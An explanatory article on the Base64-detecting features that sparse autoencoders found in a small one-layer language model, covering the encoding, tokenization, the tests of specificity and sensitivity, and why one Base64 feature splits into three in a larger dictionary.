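# Base64 and encoded-text features found by sparse autoencoders in language models

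## What are Base64 and sparse autoencoders?

Base64 is an encoding that writes every three bytes of data as four characters drawn from a set of 64 letters, digits and symbols. Programs use it to send images, keys and other binary data through channels that accept only plain text, so it appears in emails, web pages and source code, and therefore in the text that language models train on. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It breaks that activity into parts called features, many of which a person can name. A team at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs on a very small language model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one feature that fires on Base64 text, and three such features in a larger set of features.

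### How Base64 works

A byte is a group of eight bits and can take 256 values, many of which have no printable character. Base64 regroups the bits so that any bytes can be written in printable characters. In the internet standard for the format, *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), an encoder joins three bytes into 24 bits, splits them into four groups of six, and looks up each group in a table of 64 characters. Six bits can take 64 values, so each value has its own character. The values 0 to 25 stand for the capital letters A to Z, 26 to 51 for the lowercase letters, 52 to 61 for the digits, 62 for + and 63 for /.

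Take three spaces. Computers store a space as the number 32, which is 00100000 in binary.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Three bytes | 00100000 00100000 00100000 |
| The same 24 bits in sixes | 001000 000010 000000 100000 |
| As numbers | 8, 2, 0, 32 |
| As characters | I, C, A, g |

Three spaces therefore become ICAg. The second and third characters each carry bits from two different bytes, so the output does not line up with the input letter by letter, and the spaces are not visible in it. The encoding also depends on where the spaces fall in the input. Putting a letter "a" before the same three spaces gives YSAgIA==, where the equals signs are padding that the encoder adds when the last group has fewer than three bytes.

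Email attachments are sent in Base64, and most files that hold cryptographic keys and certificates use it too. A variant that replaces + and / with - and _ is safe in web addresses, and some sites use it for the identifiers in their links. Programmers also embed small images and fonts in source files as Base64. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a filter for such material in the training data for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. The filter looked for unbroken runs of at least 64 Base64 characters, along with two other kinds of encoded data. It dropped a file if any match was longer than 1,024 characters or if the matches made up more than half of the file. Shorter strings pass through a filter like this, so even a cleaned training set contains some Base64.

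### Tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens, pieces that run from one character to a whole word, and a language model reads and predicts each token as a unit. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, a compression algorithm from 1994 that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted for translation systems in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). The algorithm starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats the counting and merging as many times as the designer chooses.

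Their toy example has a vocabulary of four words: low, lowest, newer and wider. The first merges join "r" to the end-of-word marker, then "l" to "o", then "lo" to "w", then "e" to the final "r". The word "lower", which is not in the vocabulary, now splits into the known pieces "low" and "er".

Frequent strings become single tokens, while rare ones are split into fragments. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows that the tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, uses two tokens for the word "Tokenization" and one for the number 127. Most Base64 looks random, so few of its character pairs occur often enough to be merged, and it is split into short tokens such as zf, mF and Gp. Base64 strings that recur often can still get their own tokens. For example, ICAgICAg, which encodes six spaces, is a single token in the tokenizer that Bricken and colleagues used.

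### Neurons and superposition

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which it transforms in stages called layers. Many of these numbers are the outputs of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, it then replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. The neuron's output is its activation on that token. The activations of *d* neurons together give a point in a *d*-dimensional space called the activation space.

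Few neurons respond to only one kind of input. For example, one neuron in the Anthropic model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. In a *d*-dimensional space, only *d* directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and discarded the rest.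 When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, in directions that were not all perpendicular. This caused some interference, because one active feature looked like a faint activation of its neighbours.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues show why rarity matters in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), with an example about colour. Store red, green and blue in two dimensions, as three arrows 120 degrees apart:

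- red at (1, 0)
- green at (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue at (−1/2, −√3/2)

A colour is the sum of the three arrows, each scaled by the amount of that primary. A dark red, with only one third of red, is at (1/3, 0). A salmon pink, with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, is at the same point, because 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If no colour may use more than two primaries, each point represents only one colour, but salmon and white can no longer be represented. The same paper proves more generally that, with *d* neurons and *n* features in well-spread directions, a simple network can very probably recover which features are active if their expected number is at most of the order of *d*/log *n*.

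It is less certain how far this describes real language models, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. Superposition also doesn't account for every polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues first tried training models with activity so sparse that superposition could not occur, and they still got neurons that mixed unrelated inputs. This happens because mixing can give a lower loss. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and is trained on four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires on only one kind, the model predicts that kind's token perfectly but must split its prediction evenly among three tokens for the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on two kinds, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7, so training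 favours the neuron that mixes two kinds. The team gave up on building a cleaner model and instead worked on decomposing an ordinary one after training.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes the model's activations on one token, written as a vector *x*, and computes a strength for each feature. The decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the activations as closely as it can:

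*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *c*) + *a*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

Here *f* is the list of feature strengths, *x̂* is the rebuilt vector, *E* and *D* are tables of learned weights, and *a* and *c* are learned offsets. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature in activation space, scaled to length 1. The full set of features that one SAE has learned is its dictionary. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to lower this loss, averaged over all samples:

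*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, adds up the strengths of all *m* features, so every active feature increases it, and the number λ sets how much this sum counts. The penalty makes the result sparse. A dictionary with more features than there are neurons can usually rebuild the same activation in many ways, and the penalty favours using a few features that fit well.

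Suppose a model has three neurons, their activations on some token are (1.3, 2.2, 0.7), the offset *c* is zero and λ is 0.1. One feature in the dictionary has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and another has (0, 0.6, 0.8). With strengths of 2 and 1 they give

2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8).

The squared error is 0.1² + 0² + 0.1² = 0.02 and the penalty is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the loss is 0.32. Three features that each copied a single neuron would rebuild the activations exactly, but their strengths would add up to 4.2, so the loss would be 0.1 × 4.2 = 0.42. The pair therefore has the lower loss, even though its reconstruction is slightly off. An SAE always leaves some error like this, so it gives a somewhat simplified copy of what the model computed.

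Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked in parallel with the Anthropic team and used essentially the same loss on larger models. Their encoder used the decoder's weights, transposed, whereas Bricken and colleagues let the two differ and found that this helped the SAE separate features with similar directions. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that many later SAEs drop the L1 penalty and keep only the *K* largest strengths on each token. They also review the method's record since 2023 and find it mixed. In large evaluations, SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting concepts that researchers had specified in advance, and at steering a model towards them. They have been more successful at finding concepts that nobody had specified.

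### The 2023 experiment

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer, the standard design for language models, with a single layer. It has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block of 512 neurons, which processes each token's information separately. A model this small is weak, but a feature's effect on its output is close to linear, so researchers can calculate that effect almost directly. The team acknowledged that this simplicity also makes the results less likely to carry over to deeper models.

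The training text was the Pile, a public collection that the team chose over Anthropic's internal data so that others could reproduce the work. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) assembled it from 22 sources totalling 825 GiB. Four of these could easily contain Base64: 227 GiB of web pages, 95 GiB of code from GitHub, 32 GiB from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, and emails from the energy company Enron.

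After training the model on 100 billion tokens, the team ran it on 40 million passages and sampled the MLP activations at 250 tokens in each. They trained each SAE on about 8 billion of these samples. The smallest dictionary had 512 features, one for each neuron, and the largest had 131,072, or 256 for each neuron. The team did most of their detailed analysis on a dictionary of 4,096 features. When they replaced the real activations with that SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP block provides. With a dictionary of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. The team advises against treating these percentages as the share of the model they had explained, partly because some features may still respond to unrelated things when they are weakly active.

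Each feature has a label in three parts. In A/1/2357, A is the model, 1 is the SAE training run and 2357 is the number of the feature within that run. Model B has the same design and training text as model A but started from different random weights, which lets researchers check whether a feature appears in both models. Runs A/0 to A/5 use progressively larger dictionaries, with 512 features in A/0, 4,096 in A/1 and 16,384 in A/2. A label such as A/neurons/470 refers to one of model A's own neurons.

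The evidence about a feature includes both the text on which it fires and its effect on the model's predictions. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. A feature's logit weights are the amounts by which the feature, when active, raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Bricken and colleagues calculated them by multiplying the feature's direction by the weights that lead from the MLP block to the output, then shifting the results so that the median was zero. For a feature that fires on DNA sequences, the highest weights are on tokens such as AGT and GCC.

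Logit weights are computed from the model's parameters alone, so they can overstate a feature's effect. The feature might fire only where other features have already made the tokens it promotes very unlikely. Ablation tests the effect on actual text. The researcher runs a passage through the model as far as the MLP block, subtracts the feature's strength times its direction from the activations on every token, runs the rest of the model, and records how the probability of each token in the passage changes. Cunningham and colleagues ran a similar test on a feature that fires on apostrophes, and ablating it mainly lowered the score for a following "s", as in "let's". An SAE is trained only on activations, not on the model's predictions. If a feature fires on one kind of text and ablating it worsens predictions of that same kind of text, the match is evidence about the model, because the SAE's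 loss doesn't reward it.

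## How was the main Base64 feature identified and tested?

Three features in the 4,096-feature dictionary fire on Base64. Bricken and colleagues chose the most active of them, A/1/2357, for detailed study. It interested them partly because they had already found a Base64 neuron in earlier models. They ran it through the same tests as three other features, which fire on Arabic script, Hebrew and DNA sequences. For each of the four they tried to show that the feature

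- fires almost only in its own context (specificity)
- fires on most of that context (sensitivity)
- changes the model's predictions in a way that fits the context
- does not correspond to any single neuron
- has a close counterpart in a separately trained model.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of short research notes, defines specificity as the probability that the concept is present when the feature fires, and sensitivity as the probability that the feature fires when the concept is present. For example, a feature that fired on 1% of Base64 tokens and on nothing else would have perfect specificity but a sensitivity of only 1%.

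Bricken and colleagues tested specificity (whether the feature fires only on Base64) more carefully than sensitivity (whether it fires on all Base64). They wanted features that have one meaning, unlike most neurons. A feature that fires only on one rare kind of text can't be mixing unrelated kinds, even if it misses much of that text.

The team picked these four contexts because a program can recognise them from their characters. Their example of a context that no simple formula would pick out is text about fantasy games. They call the chosen features "cherry-picked", and the tests of A/1/2357 therefore show that an SAE can find a clean feature but are weak evidence about the average one. To assess the average feature, the team ran a separate study in which one author scored features and neurons on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and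 0 for neurons.

### A score for Base64

To test a feature on millions of tokens, the team needed to label text automatically. For each context they wrote a proxy, a simple computed score for how likely a string is to belong to that context. The Base64 proxy for a string *s* is

log( P(*s* | Base64) / P(*s*) )

The numerator is the probability of getting *s* by typing random Base64. The proxy calculates this by multiplying the probabilities of the characters in *s*, which are 1/64 for each of the 64 allowed characters and 10⁻¹⁰ for any other. The denominator is the probability of *s* in the dataset as a whole, which the team estimated by multiplying the overall frequencies of the tokens in *s*. A positive score means that the string is more likely as random Base64 than as ordinary text.

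The table works this out for three tokens, using natural logarithms. The frequencies are invented for illustration.

| Token | Invented frequency | Probability as Base64 | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zf | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1/64² = 1 in 4,096 | 244 | 5.5 |
| fr | 1 in 20,000 | 1/64² = 1 in 4,096 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| house | 1 in 50,000 | 1/64⁵ = 1 in 1.07 billion | 0.00005 | −10.0 |

Every letter of "house" is a valid Base64 character, but random typing would almost never produce the word, so it scores far below zero. A space is not a valid character, so adding one before the word would multiply the numerator by 10⁻¹⁰ and lower the score by another 23.

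A string's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. A feature may fire more strongly towards the end of a long string, so the team gave each token the highest score of any string that ends with it. After "zf", the token "fr" scores 5.5 + 1.6 = 7.1. After "house", the two tokens together would score −8.4, so "fr" keeps its own score of 1.6. The team used a logarithm because a feature adds to the model's logits, which are on a logarithmic scale, and they expected training to push features towards tracking quantities of this kind.

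The formula gives a token of two legal characters a score above zero on its own whenever the token is rarer than 1 in 4,096, and many fragments of ordinary words and code must meet that condition. The eight-character token ICAgICAg is plainly Base64, but it would have to be rarer than 1 in 281 trillion to score above zero by itself, and the model's whole training run had only 100 billion tokens. The proxy treats Base64 as random, so it underrates strings that recur often enough for the tokenizer to give them a token of their own. It also penalises the equals signs that pad the end of many Base64 strings, because they are not among the 64 characters.

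### Specificity

For each feature, the team drew a histogram of its activation strengths, coloured by the tokens' proxy scores, and showed random examples from each level of strength beside it. The weaker levels matter because many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning in their strongest examples, and their other meanings appear only in weaker ones.

The team reports its most detailed figures for the Arabic feature. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that feature is active. The share is only 25% where the feature is barely active and rises to 98% where its activation is above 5. The weak activations matter less because, in a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation.

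The team concluded from the histogram and the examples that A/1/2357 is quite specific to Base64, but gave no percentages. The histogram is weaker evidence here than it is for Arabic. Software can identify Arabic characters reliably because they have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. The Base64 proxy also gives high scores to hexadecimal, a way of writing numbers with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F, so the histogram would not reveal whether A/1/2357 fired on both encodings. The random examples are a better check because a person can tell the two encodings apart. The dictionary also has a separate feature for hexadecimal, A/1/3817.

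### Comparison with single neurons

An SAE could simply copy a neuron that already had a clear meaning. To check for this, the team searched the model's 512 neurons for the one whose activations had the highest Pearson correlation with those of A/1/2357 over about 40 million examples. Pearson correlation is 1 when two quantities rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The team also tried picking the neuron with the largest weight in a feature's direction, but this occasionally missed a similar neuron, perhaps because neurons differ in how strongly they typically activate.

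The neuron that best matches A/1/2357 is A/neurons/470, with a correlation of only 0.18. It responds noticeably to Base64, but also to code, HTML labels, parts of web addresses and much else. It somewhat raises the scores of Base64 tokens, but it raises the scores of other tokens, such as filename endings, by more. A/1/2357 has a much closer match in the second model, with a correlation of 0.85.

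Someone reading through the neurons one at a time might still have noticed Base64 in neuron 470, but they would have had much more trouble finding Arabic. When the team searched the top 20 examples of every neuron for Arabic script, they found a single Arabic example, in one neuron. The direction of the Arabic feature draws on at least 27 neurons with weights of magnitude 0.1 or more, and the three largest weights by magnitude are negative. The SAE therefore contributed less for Base64, which it separated from the other material in neuron 470, than for Arabic, which was almost invisible in individual neurons.

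### Effect on predictions

The logit weights of A/1/2357 form two peaks. Most tokens are in the larger one, which the team attributes mainly to interference between features. The smaller peak, to the right, contains tokens that are highly specific to Base64, and the feature raises their scores the most. The Arabic feature also has two peaks, but they are clearly separated. For Base64, the right side of the main peak contains tokens that are neutral or lean slightly towards Base64, and it merges gradually into the second peak.

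The team's explanation is that tokens belong to Base64 to varying degrees, whereas a token made of Arabic characters either occurs mainly in Arabic script or doesn't. For example, "fr" is both a fragment of Base64 and a common abbreviation for French, and any token made of English letters could turn up in a Base64 string.

Suppose a model first predicts every token at its ordinary frequency, using the invented frequencies above, and then detects that the text is random Base64. On the proxy's assumptions, "zf" and "fr" should now be equally likely, at 1 in 4,096. Since "fr" was 50 times as common, its logit should rise by only 1.6, while the logit of "zf" should rise by 5.5. These increases equal the proxy scores. Because token frequencies vary continuously, the ideal increases do too, so we would expect a feature that works well to have a gradual boundary.

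The team also reports that ablating the Base64 feature in the running model lowers the probabilities of the appropriate tokens. They tried the reverse too, holding a feature at a high value while the model writes, which they call pinning. In the Arabic test, for example, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which have an obvious continuation, and set the Arabic feature to the highest value they had observed. For the features they pinned, including Base64, the generated text matched their interpretation.

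The smallest dictionary has one Base64 feature, which shows a related effect. The feature raises the probability of tokens such as Qg and zA, and when the model produces one of them, that token activates the feature again at the next step. This loop tends to keep the model writing Base64 once it has started.

A/1/2357 fires on Base64 and also makes the model more likely to predict it. The SAE's training did not reward this match, so these results are the best evidence that the feature is part of how the model works.

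### Sensitivity and the low correlation

The team measured the correlation between proxy and feature for all four contexts. This was the weakest result for A/1/2357.

| Context | Feature | Correlation with proxy | Other features the team names for this context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | A/1/2937 | 0.80 | none |
| Arabic script | A/1/3450 | 0.74 | three |
| Hebrew | A/1/416 | 0.55 | one |
| Base64 | A/1/2357 | 0.38 | two |

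The four figures are not strictly comparable. For DNA, the team made the proxy binary and scored only groups of at least two tokens, because a token like CAT more often refers to the animal than to part of a gene. For Arabic, they applied a threshold at zero. They mention neither step for Base64. Still, 0.38 is low, and they believe the main reason is that the proxy is too broad. For example, it scores hexadecimal highly because hexadecimal looks very different from most of the dataset, but A/1/3817 fires on hexadecimal instead of A/1/2357.

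The proxy's formula makes this plausible because it compares Base64 only with ordinary text, and Base64 is usually the better explanation for a hexadecimal string. It doesn't compare Base64 with hexadecimal, which uses only 16 characters. A random string of eight hexadecimal characters is 4⁸, or about 65,000, times more likely as hexadecimal than as Base64.

A rough calculation shows how much this explanation has to account for. Treat the feature and the proxy as simple on-off signals that are both rare. Their correlation is then approximately

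*r* ≈ √(*a* × *b*)

where *a* is the share of the feature's tokens that the proxy also marks, and *b* is the share of the proxy's tokens on which the feature also fires. If *r* is 0.38, *a* × *b* is about 0.14. Suppose the feature fires only on tokens that the proxy marks, so that *a* is 1. The feature then fires on about one in seven of the proxy's tokens, and there are several ways to explain the other six:

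- None of them is Base64. The proxy is far too broad, and the feature's sensitivity could be 100%.
- All of them are Base64. The proxy is accurate, and the feature's sensitivity is 14%.
- Half of all the tokens that the proxy marks are Base64, and the feature fires on about 29% of those.

These percentages are only illustrations, because the real signals vary in strength, which also affects the correlation. But they show that a correlation of 0.38 is compatible with almost any level of sensitivity, so it could result from either a bad proxy or a feature that misses most of its context.

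Part of the gap certainly arises because A/1/2357 does not fire on single digits inside Base64, where another feature does. Digits are 10 of the 64 characters. In a thread about the paper, one of its authors, thebasepoint (2023), described the feature as firing on all Base64 strings except the single digits. If that is literally true, the feature's sensitivity is high and the proxy causes most of the gap. But the description is informal and not supported by a measured rate.

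Bricken and colleagues could have tested whether the feature misses real Base64 by using the method they applied to DNA. There they examined individual cases where the proxy and the feature disagreed, and the feature was right in all but two. The proxy had missed DNA written with spaces, for instance, and the characters 5'- that often introduce a sequence. For Base64, they could check how many of the cases where the proxy scores highly but the feature doesn't fire are really Base64. An easier and more direct test would be to encode random bytes as Base64, run the text through the model and count the tokens on which A/1/2357 fires. They report no such count. Their explanation is probably right that hexadecimal and short fragments inflate the proxy, since these must have some effect, but it doesn't establish the feature's sensitivity.

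Sensitivity has remained harder to establish than specificity. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and tested their main examples only for specificity and for influence on the model's behaviour. They found that the proxies did not extend to more abstract features, so they had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well each feature's description fitted the text that activated it. These ratings can't show which relevant text a feature misses, because they cover only text on which it is active.

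Two months later, researchers at Anthropic tested how often four of those features failed to fire when their assigned concept was present. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant 160,000 short passages were to each concept. One concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, was too rare to test. The other three features mostly did not fire on passages where their concept was present. For example, the brain sciences feature did not fire at all on a passage about the regrowth of nerve fibres, nor did the tourist attractions feature on a description of Angkor Wat. Related features often fired on the tokens that the main one missed, so the researchers warned against judging how well an SAE represents a concept by the sensitivity of a single feature.

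Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, got more favourable results with a different test. They gave a language model 15 texts on which a feature fires, had it write ten similar ones, and measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it. In a dictionary of about a million features for Google's model Gemma 2 2B, they found 1,347 features that scored very high for interpretability. Only 82 of these fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges confirmed that the failures were real, rating 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million.

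The two tests measure sensitivity against different things, which probably explains much of the difference. The Anthropic researchers started from a concept that a person had named, while Tian and colleagues started from the texts on which the feature already fires. The choice of concept also affects the measured sensitivity of A/1/2357. If the concept is "Base64", each single digit the feature doesn't fire on counts as a miss, but its sensitivity could be close to perfect if the concept is "Base64, apart from single digits".

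## Why did one Base64 feature become three in a larger dictionary?

The 512-feature dictionary of Bricken and colleagues has one Base64 feature, A/0/45, which appears to fire on every token of a Base64 string. Their 4,096-feature dictionary has three, A/1/2357, A/1/2364 and A/1/1544, which together seem to cover the same tokens as A/0/45. They found "many more" in their 16,384-feature dictionary but did not give a count or describe what each feature fires on.

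The team trained all three dictionaries on the same model with the same L1 penalty, so the extra Base64 features come from the larger dictionary, not from a change in the model. They call it feature splitting when several narrower features replace one broad feature in a larger dictionary. Most of the added features represent things other than Base64, since the second dictionary is eight times as large as the first but has only three times as many Base64 features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) estimates that when an SAE's dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest resemble features of the smaller dictionary but fire more sparsely.

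Having three features for Base64 looked like a fault at first, and the team discusses them among the features that "seemed like bugs". On inspection, the three respond to different things. A/1/2357 fires mainly on letters, A/1/2364 fires mainly on digits, and A/1/1544 responds to Base64 that encodes readable text.

### Letters and digits

The letter feature and the digit feature promote largely the same tokens, such as zf, mF and Gp, but the digit feature has much lower logit weights for digits. So after a digit, the model predicts more Base64, though not another digit.

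The team attributes the split to the tokenizer. The encoding itself gives no reason to treat digits separately, because when Base64 encodes random bytes, a digit is as likely after a 7 as after a q. But the tokenizer has a token for 89, so it cuts the string Bq89mp into Bq, 89 and mp, never into Bq, 8, 9 and mp. If the model reads an 8 as its own token, the next character can't be a digit, because the tokenizer would have merged the two.

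We can work out what this rule is worth in an idealised random string, where all 64 characters are equally likely. Each character then takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits to predict. After a lone digit the rule excludes 10 characters and leaves 54, which saves

log₂(64/54) ≈ 0.25 bits,

or about 4% of the six. The tokenizer does not create this information. To predict the token 8, a model must predict both an 8 and a non-digit after it, which has a probability of 1/64 × 54/64 and costs about 6.25 bits. The next character then costs 5.75 bits, so the pair costs 12 bits, as it would without any merging. A model that ignored the rule would spend 6.25 bits and then another 6. Lone digits are common enough for this to matter, since they make up about one character in nine of such a string.

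However, the rule applies to all text, not only Base64, so other parts of the model could learn it too, and A/1/2364 may supply only some of the 0.25 bits. Perhaps its role is to avoid wrongly raising the scores of digits after a lone digit. A general Base64 feature raises them along with the scores of other characters, while a separate feature can raise only the others.

The rule has occasional exceptions in some tokenizers. As *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024) points out, GPT-2's tokenizer splits 2249 into 2 and 249, so a lone digit comes before more digits. But in random Base64, only about one in 260 runs of digits is four or more digits long, so such exceptions would barely weaken the rule.

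The team calls its explanation likely, and it could be tested on other models. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists several families, including Alibaba's Qwen models and the early versions of Meta's Llama, whose tokenizers give every digit its own token. In these models, a single-digit token doesn't help predict the next character. If the explanation is right, there should be no reason for a Base64 feature that fires on digits to give other digits low weights. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. If such a tokenizer splits runs of digits into threes from the left, a single-digit token always ends its run. Another digit never follows it, so the low weights should reappear.

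Trenton Bricken, the 2023 paper's first author, described the effect in a 2024 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*. He recalled that one Base64 feature "fired for numbers and predicted more of those", but the paper's comparison of logit weights shows the opposite. Though it was a passing remark, it misses the point of the example, because a feature that predicted more digits after a lone digit would be wrong almost every time.

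### Why splitting lowers the training loss

The tokenizer makes it useful for the model to treat letters and digits differently. But the SAE's loss doesn't reward better predictions, so the reason the SAE has two features for them lies in the geometry of the activations.

Suppose that the model's activations on Base64 letters form one arrow of length 1, and its activations on Base64 digits form another, 30 degrees away. The angle is invented for illustration. In a suitable pair of coordinates the arrows are

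- letters at (0.966, 0.259)
- digits at (0.966, −0.259).

Suppose letters and digits are equally common, and λ, which sets the size of the L1 penalty, is 0.1 as in the earlier example. If the dictionary has one feature for both, its best direction is halfway between them, at (1, 0). The dictionary then reconstructs every letter and digit as (0.916, 0). The strength is slightly below 0.966 because the penalty shrinks activations. The reconstruction loses the second coordinate, which is the only thing that separates letters from digits.

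With two features, each can point along its own arrow and fire with a strength of 0.95. The third arrangement in the table keeps the shared direction (1, 0) and adds a small correction, (0, 1) for letters and (0, −1) for digits.

| Dictionary | Features active on each token | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | 1 | 0.0695 | 0.0916 | 0.1611 |
| One shared feature and two corrections | 2 | 0.0050 | 0.1125 | 0.1175 |
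| One letter feature and one digit feature | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0950 | 0.0975 |

Splitting the shared feature cuts the loss by about 40%, because the error almost disappears while the penalty rises only slightly. The numbers depend on the angle and on λ, but if λ is low enough for the features to fire at all, two features that each fit one arrow always give a lower loss than one feature that fits neither.

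The middle row has one feature for Base64 and others for the kind of character, which a person might find the most natural arrangement. It rebuilds the arrows well but still scores worse than the plain pair, even though it uses three features. This is because the L1 penalty measures the total distance travelled along feature directions, and two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third.

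*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) opens with the Base64 features as an example of a general version of this argument. Dorrell proves that in a dictionary with the lowest possible loss, no feature fires only when some other feature is also firing. Such a dictionary therefore can't contain both a feature for all Base64 and a feature for digits in Base64. Dorrell concludes that splitting is not evidence against a general representation of Base64 inside the model, since the training objective would split it anyway. The proof assumes that the feature strengths are the best possible for every token, which a real encoder only approximates. Still, in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, no pair among 3,700 of the more active features broke the condition.

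*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a related result for representations that vary continuously in several dimensions. Even when a set of perpendicular features can already reconstruct such a representation exactly, adding a feature whose direction lies between them lowers the loss. The proof depends on the L1 penalty and does not extend to SAEs that keep only the *K* largest activations. As an example of splitting in practice, Dalili and Mahdavi identified 77 SAE features in Mistral-7B that respond to the names of the twelve months.

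Even if splitting always lowers the loss, the smallest dictionary has only one Base64 feature because its features are limited and lower the loss more on other text. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models SAE training as an allocation problem, in which each feature goes where it reduces the average loss most. In the example above, splitting lowers the loss by about 0.064 on each Base64 token. An arrow of length 1 that no feature covers has a loss of 1, and giving it its own feature lowers that loss by about 0.90. A new feature therefore lowers the average loss more on the uncovered text, unless that text is more than 14 times rarer than Base64. A dictionary of 512 features probably leaves many fairly common kinds of text uncovered. With 4,096 features, the kinds still uncovered are rarer, so splitting the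 Base64 feature lowers the average loss more than covering one of them.

How far a feature can split depends on the activations. Dorrell shows that another feature can lower the loss only if the reconstruction error on some token is longer than λ/2, in the notation used here. In the example, λ/2 is 0.05, and the error has a length of 0.26 with one feature and exactly 0.05 with two, so a third would not lower the loss. But real activations on Base64 letters vary with the token and the text before it, so they do not all lie on a single arrow. In principle, the splitting could then continue until every distinct direction in the data had its own feature.

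Trained SAEs may stop splitting features much earlier. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of features divided the circle into shorter and shorter arcs. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs did not divide the shape this way, and the loss soon levelled off. The team could not tell which case is closer to real language models, so it is hard to predict how many Base64 features a much larger dictionary would contain.

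### Similar directions

The three Base64 features of the middle dictionary have similar decoder directions, as the geometric argument assumes. Bricken and colleagues saw the same pattern across dictionaries when they plotted the decoder directions from the three smallest ones on a single map with UMAP, a method that places points in two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. The Base64 features formed a cluster, as did those for Arabic script and many other contexts. In the interview with Patel, Bricken gave the example of a small dictionary with one bird feature and a larger dictionary whose features for particular birds point to a similar region of the space.

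Similar directions make it harder for the encoder to separate the features. If the encoder in the example reused the decoder's directions, the letter feature would get a reading of 1 on letters and 0.87 (cos 30°) on digits. An offset large enough to silence it on digits would leave a strength of only 0.13 on letters. An encoder direction at right angles to the digit feature's decoder direction would instead give a reading of zero on digits, and it could be scaled up to give the right strength on letters.

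The trained SAE does something similar but less extreme. The encoder directions of its three Base64 features still resemble one another, but less closely than the decoder directions do. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who repeated the work on another one-layer model, reports in a comment published with the paper that a feature's encoder and decoder directions often differ in that model too. Their median cosine similarity was only 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

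The clusters surprised the team because their earlier toy networks had spread features out roughly evenly to limit interference. The team thinks related features may sit close together because they tend to fire together or because they have similar effects on the output, and suspects the second reason matters more. Its example is the letter and digit features, which should lead to nearly the same predictions, so the model can produce nearly the same neuron activations for both. Interference between them also does little harm, because if the letter feature is faintly active on a digit, most of the tokens it promotes are still the right ones.

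This makes the clusters plausible but doesn't prove the explanation. In the team's model, the 512 neurons feed into only 128 numbers, so very different patterns of neuron activity can have the same effect on the output, and features with similar effects on the predictions need not have similar directions.

### The idealised features

The team conjectured from these clusters that there is an idealised set of features, which an SAE would find if its dictionary had no size limit. Many of these "true features" would form tight clusters. A smaller dictionary doesn't have room for them all, so it covers them with fewer, less specific features. On this view, A/0/45 summarises a Base64 cluster, the three features in the next dictionary summarise it in more detail, and the larger group among 16,384 features does so in more detail still.

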